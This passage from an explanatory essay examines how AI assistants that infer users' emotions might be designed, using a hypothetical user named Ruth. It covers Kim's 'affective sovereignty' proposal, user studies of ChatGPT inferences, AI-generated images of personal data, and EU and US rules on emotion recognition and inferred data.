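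In a third version, the assistant says nothing until Ruth asks why she is so tired on Mondays. It then gives her the two facts and a button to delete them. This answers a question she already had, but she won't learn the facts if she doesn't ask.

### How much evidence supports each choice

No study described here has tested whether any of these choices improves users' self-knowledge. The table shows what support each one has.

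| Design choice | Support | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show data before a label | Indirect | The same skin readings led people to different judgments of their emotions, depending on the label |
| Ask for the user's reading first | Indirect, mixed | People who judged faces before seeing an AI's answer still picked up its bias |
| Offer several explanations | Mostly argument | People recognized generic descriptions fairly well when they could compare several |
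| State uncertainty | Argument only | None |
| Comment on actions, not character | Indirect | Feedback helped more when it concerned the task than when it threatened self-esteem |
| Let users reject or delete inferences | Direct evidence that users want it, none that it helps them know themselves | Interviews with ChatGPT users |
| Stay silent by default | Indirect | Hidden step counts barely changed behavior, while false sleep scores changed how tired people felt |

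Asking Ruth for her own interpretation before offering a label keeps the label from influencing her first answer, but perhaps not later ones, since she may come to expect it. The assistant would at least have a record of what she said in the first week.

A stated probability helps only if it is accurate. In the earlier example of an assistant that was right on 60% of evenings, only 27% of its "anxious" labels were correct. If it told Ruth it was 60% sure she was anxious, it would overstate the chance more than twofold, and the number might make the label more convincing.

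Comments on actions have the advantage that users can check them. Ruth can find out whether she postponed three Monday meetings, but not whether she is "a worrier". In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim asks whether offering several explanations would stop people from describing themselves in ever fewer terms, and treats this as a question for experiments.

Silence protects Ruth only if the assistant also stops using the inference, since a hidden note can still change how it treats her.

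### Kim's proposal for affective sovereignty

Kim has also proposed a general principle for systems that interpret emotions, "affective sovereignty", which is a person's right to remain the final interpreter of their own feelings. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim describes a job candidate who received a low score for enthusiasm in an automated video interview. She said she had been nervous, and that in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she had no way to contest the score.

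The proposal has five parts, which might work like this for Ruth:

- **Abstention:** when the assistant is unsure, it asks her or says nothing.
- **Correction:** she can explain that she was on the phone, and it stops repeating the mistake.
- **Override:** if they disagree about her feelings, her account prevails.
- **Scoping:** she decides what it may interpret, such as her sleep but not her messages.
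- **Audit:** others can check how often it contradicts users and whether it acts on their corrections.

Kim builds these rules into the quantity that the system tries to minimize:

cost = prediction error + override cost + manipulation penalty

The penalty for overriding users increases when the system contradicts what they report, and the penalty for manipulation increases when it coerces or deceives them. A system that is uncertain therefore does better by asking users than by making assertions.

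In computer simulations, the rules made the system contradict users' reports less often (14.1%, down from 32.4%) and repeat mistakes less often after a correction (13.2%, down from 36.4%). In exchange, the system left about 70% of decisions to the user, which Kim regards as respect rather than inefficiency.

Much of this improvement could come simply from the system giving fewer verdicts. If the first figure counts all decisions and the original system always gave a verdict, a system that withheld its verdict at random 70% of the time would contradict users in only 9.7% of cases (0.3 × 32.4%), which is lower than Kim's rate. A low override score therefore means little unless researchers also report how much the system missed. Kim planned a study with 48 people but had not run it when the paper appeared.

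The main drawback of the proposal is that the assistant may withhold a correct warning, or the user may dismiss it. In the earlier example, the assistant caught 12 of Ruth's 20 anxious evenings and raised 32 false alarms. Suppose a more cautious version catches 5 and raises 4 false alarms. More than half of its warnings would be right, but it would miss 15 anxious evenings instead of 8.

An assistant that misses a user's uneasy Sunday does little harm. But someone with bipolar disorder may feel wonderful at the start of a manic episode and reject a warning they badly need. Kim accepts that people's accounts of themselves can be defensive or mistaken, and wants neither the person nor the system to have the final say. One compromise is to let users reject an interpretation but still show them the observation behind it, such as five nights with three hours of sleep. Patients could also decide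 while they are well whom the assistant should contact if the signs return.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, also gives the person the final say, because there are limits to what machines can measure. Those limits are a good reason to distrust a system's conclusion, but they don't make the person's own account correct.

Kim later identified a gap in the override score. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* discusses a Stanford finding that 36.3% of chatbot responses summarized users' words back to them. Suppose Ruth writes that she dreads Monday but is looking forward to seeing her colleagues, and the assistant replies, "It sounds like you're anxious about tomorrow." The reply leaves out half of what she said, but the score doesn't change because the reply doesn't contradict her.

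### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues used their own tool to draw 215 inferences from the chats of 18 ChatGPT users, then asked the users what control they wanted over the inferences. Participants rated 166 as accurate but thought the system didn't need 23 of those. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

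People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.8 for those that were neither.

Many errors arose because the tool treated a task as a statement about the user. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, it took a detail from the advertisement as a fact about that person. After another brainstormed for a business course, it inferred that they were interested in acting. A third participant wanted to be able to tell it, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

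Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones and let temporary ones expire. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less comfortable with use by advertisers (2.58) or by outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.34). They were more protective of inferences about relationships than about interests. They decided what to correct or restrict by looking at the messages behind each inference, which supports showing users those messages.

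The 18 participants lived in the United States and knew AI well, and the researchers asked about their preferences but didn't ask what they had learned. A delete button also lets users remove accurate but unwelcome statements as easily as mistakes.

### Turning personal data into pictures

An assistant could also leave the interpretation to the user. In *Reimagining Personal Data*, Park, Kim and Lim (2025) had 16 people in their twenties log data in an app every day for three weeks, such as step counts, screen time, moods or the music they had played. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned each entry into a description of a scene, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew it. The researchers told GPT-4 to leave out numbers and text, vary the style and avoid images that people would easily connect with the data.

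Twelve participants said a picture that didn't seem to match their data encouraged them to see an experience differently. One had written only about the dark side of an event, saw both dark and hopeful elements in the image, and decided the event hadn't been so bad. Another felt less guilty about her screen time. But one participant wrote that when an image mirrored her sadness, she wondered whether this was really what was inside her and felt more depressed.

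Participants treated the pictures as the AI's view of them even though the pictures carried no label, and one called that view "more objective". Another made images from her music and noticed that an island gradually came to look like home, which made her more certain about where she belonged. But the app was designed to produce varied and unexpected pictures, so some of the changes she saw may have had nothing to do with her.

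Five participants generated several images from the same data, some to find the best fit. Seven showed their images to other people. One of the seven thought his interpretation might be right if a friend read the image the same way, but two people can agree that a picture is gloomy without knowing anything about the person whose data produced it. The study had no comparison group and didn't check whether anyone's new view of themselves was accurate, so it shows that ambiguous feedback can make people reflect, but not that it helps them know themselves.

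### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data derived from their body or behavior, such as their face, voice or pulse. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions from such data in workplaces and education (Marassi, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025).

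According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines extend the Act's ban on emotion recognition to hiring and admissions. The exceptions for medical and safety purposes are narrow under the guidelines. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing fraud. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an airline may use AI to detect tired pilots.

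The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* points out. An employer who uses software to detect anger in employees' voices violates the ban, but one who uses it to detect anger in their emails does not, though other laws may apply. The ban also doesn't stop call centers from analyzing their customers' voices.

Outside work and education, the EU AI Act requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell people that they are exposed to it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the example of a wearable that infers mood. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), people must know by the time they first encounter the system. For a computer game that reads players' faces, the guidelines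 suggest a pop-up message before the game. The Act itself doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is there, and it exempts some uses by law enforcement.

The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. These were due to apply in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law signed on July 8 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that a Commission draft would count smartwatch features that detect feelings from heart rate as high-risk. So in December 2026, the maker of such a watch has to tell wearers that the watch infers their mood but doesn't yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

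The rules therefore depend more on the data the assistant uses than on what it tells Ruth. They probably apply if it calls her anxious because of her pulse, but they don't apply if it reaches the same conclusion from her messages and calendar.

### Rights over inferences in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers text as well as biometric data. It gives people rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, with some exceptions. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, which suggests that an assistant's opinion of a user is the user's personal data too. In 2022 the court ruled that information that indirectly reveals something sensitive gets the same extra protection as information that states it. Regulators have also used the GDPR against emotion recognition.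 For example, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded voices.

The right to correction works better for facts than for inferences. Ruth can prove that her recorded date of birth is wrong, but she would struggle to prove that she wasn't anxious. The company could also defend its record as correct because the system did estimate a 70% chance of anxiety. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that European law gives people little protection against inferences, and that companies should have to justify the riskiest ones before using them. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case reported in August 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

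In the United States, legal rules on inferences about people vary by state. California's privacy law counts inferences about someone's psychological trends, behavior and attitudes as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even if the company generated them itself. But the right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer", which may not include the company's own conclusions. Washington's My Health My Data Act explicitly protects health information that a company infers from other data.

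Some states restrict the use of AI to detect emotions, while others require a form of it. A 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. New York requires companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and California requires them to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. These laws address different dangers, but a blanket ban on inferring feelings would be hard to defend because it would also stop chatbots from detecting suicidal thoughts.

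### What developers' policies say

AI developers' published rules mostly restrict what their customers may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, much like the EU's ban, forbade inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's usage policy also restricts emotion recognition. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew facial-analysis features meant to infer emotional states, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are.

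Developers look for signs of distress in their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Developers can use such detection to direct people to help without having the chatbot tell them what they feel.

When OpenAI introduced long-term memory for ChatGPT in 2024, it said it was steering the chatbot away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless users asked it to. A later audit of ChatGPT's memories still found a lot of health information, though it defined the category broadly.

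### When an assistant misdescribes a consenting adult

Suppose Ruth lives in France and has agreed to let an assistant read her messages and calendar at home. It wrongly tells her she is an anxious person, and she believes it. The emotion recognition rules in the EU's AI Act don't apply, because the assistant used no biometric data. The Act also bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but an unintentional error is unlikely to fall under that ban. Ruth can have the assistant's record of this deleted, but that won't change what she now thinks of herself. Consumer law might help if the company advertised a level of accuracy it couldn't demonstrate.

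None of these rules requires the company to find out whether its users come to know themselves better or worse. Lawmakers could require the largest companies to test this and publish the results. Critics could object that testing is expensive, or that adults are free to read horoscopes, which nobody tests. But Ruth has more reason to think that an assistant is describing her in particular, so its mistakes are easier for her to believe.
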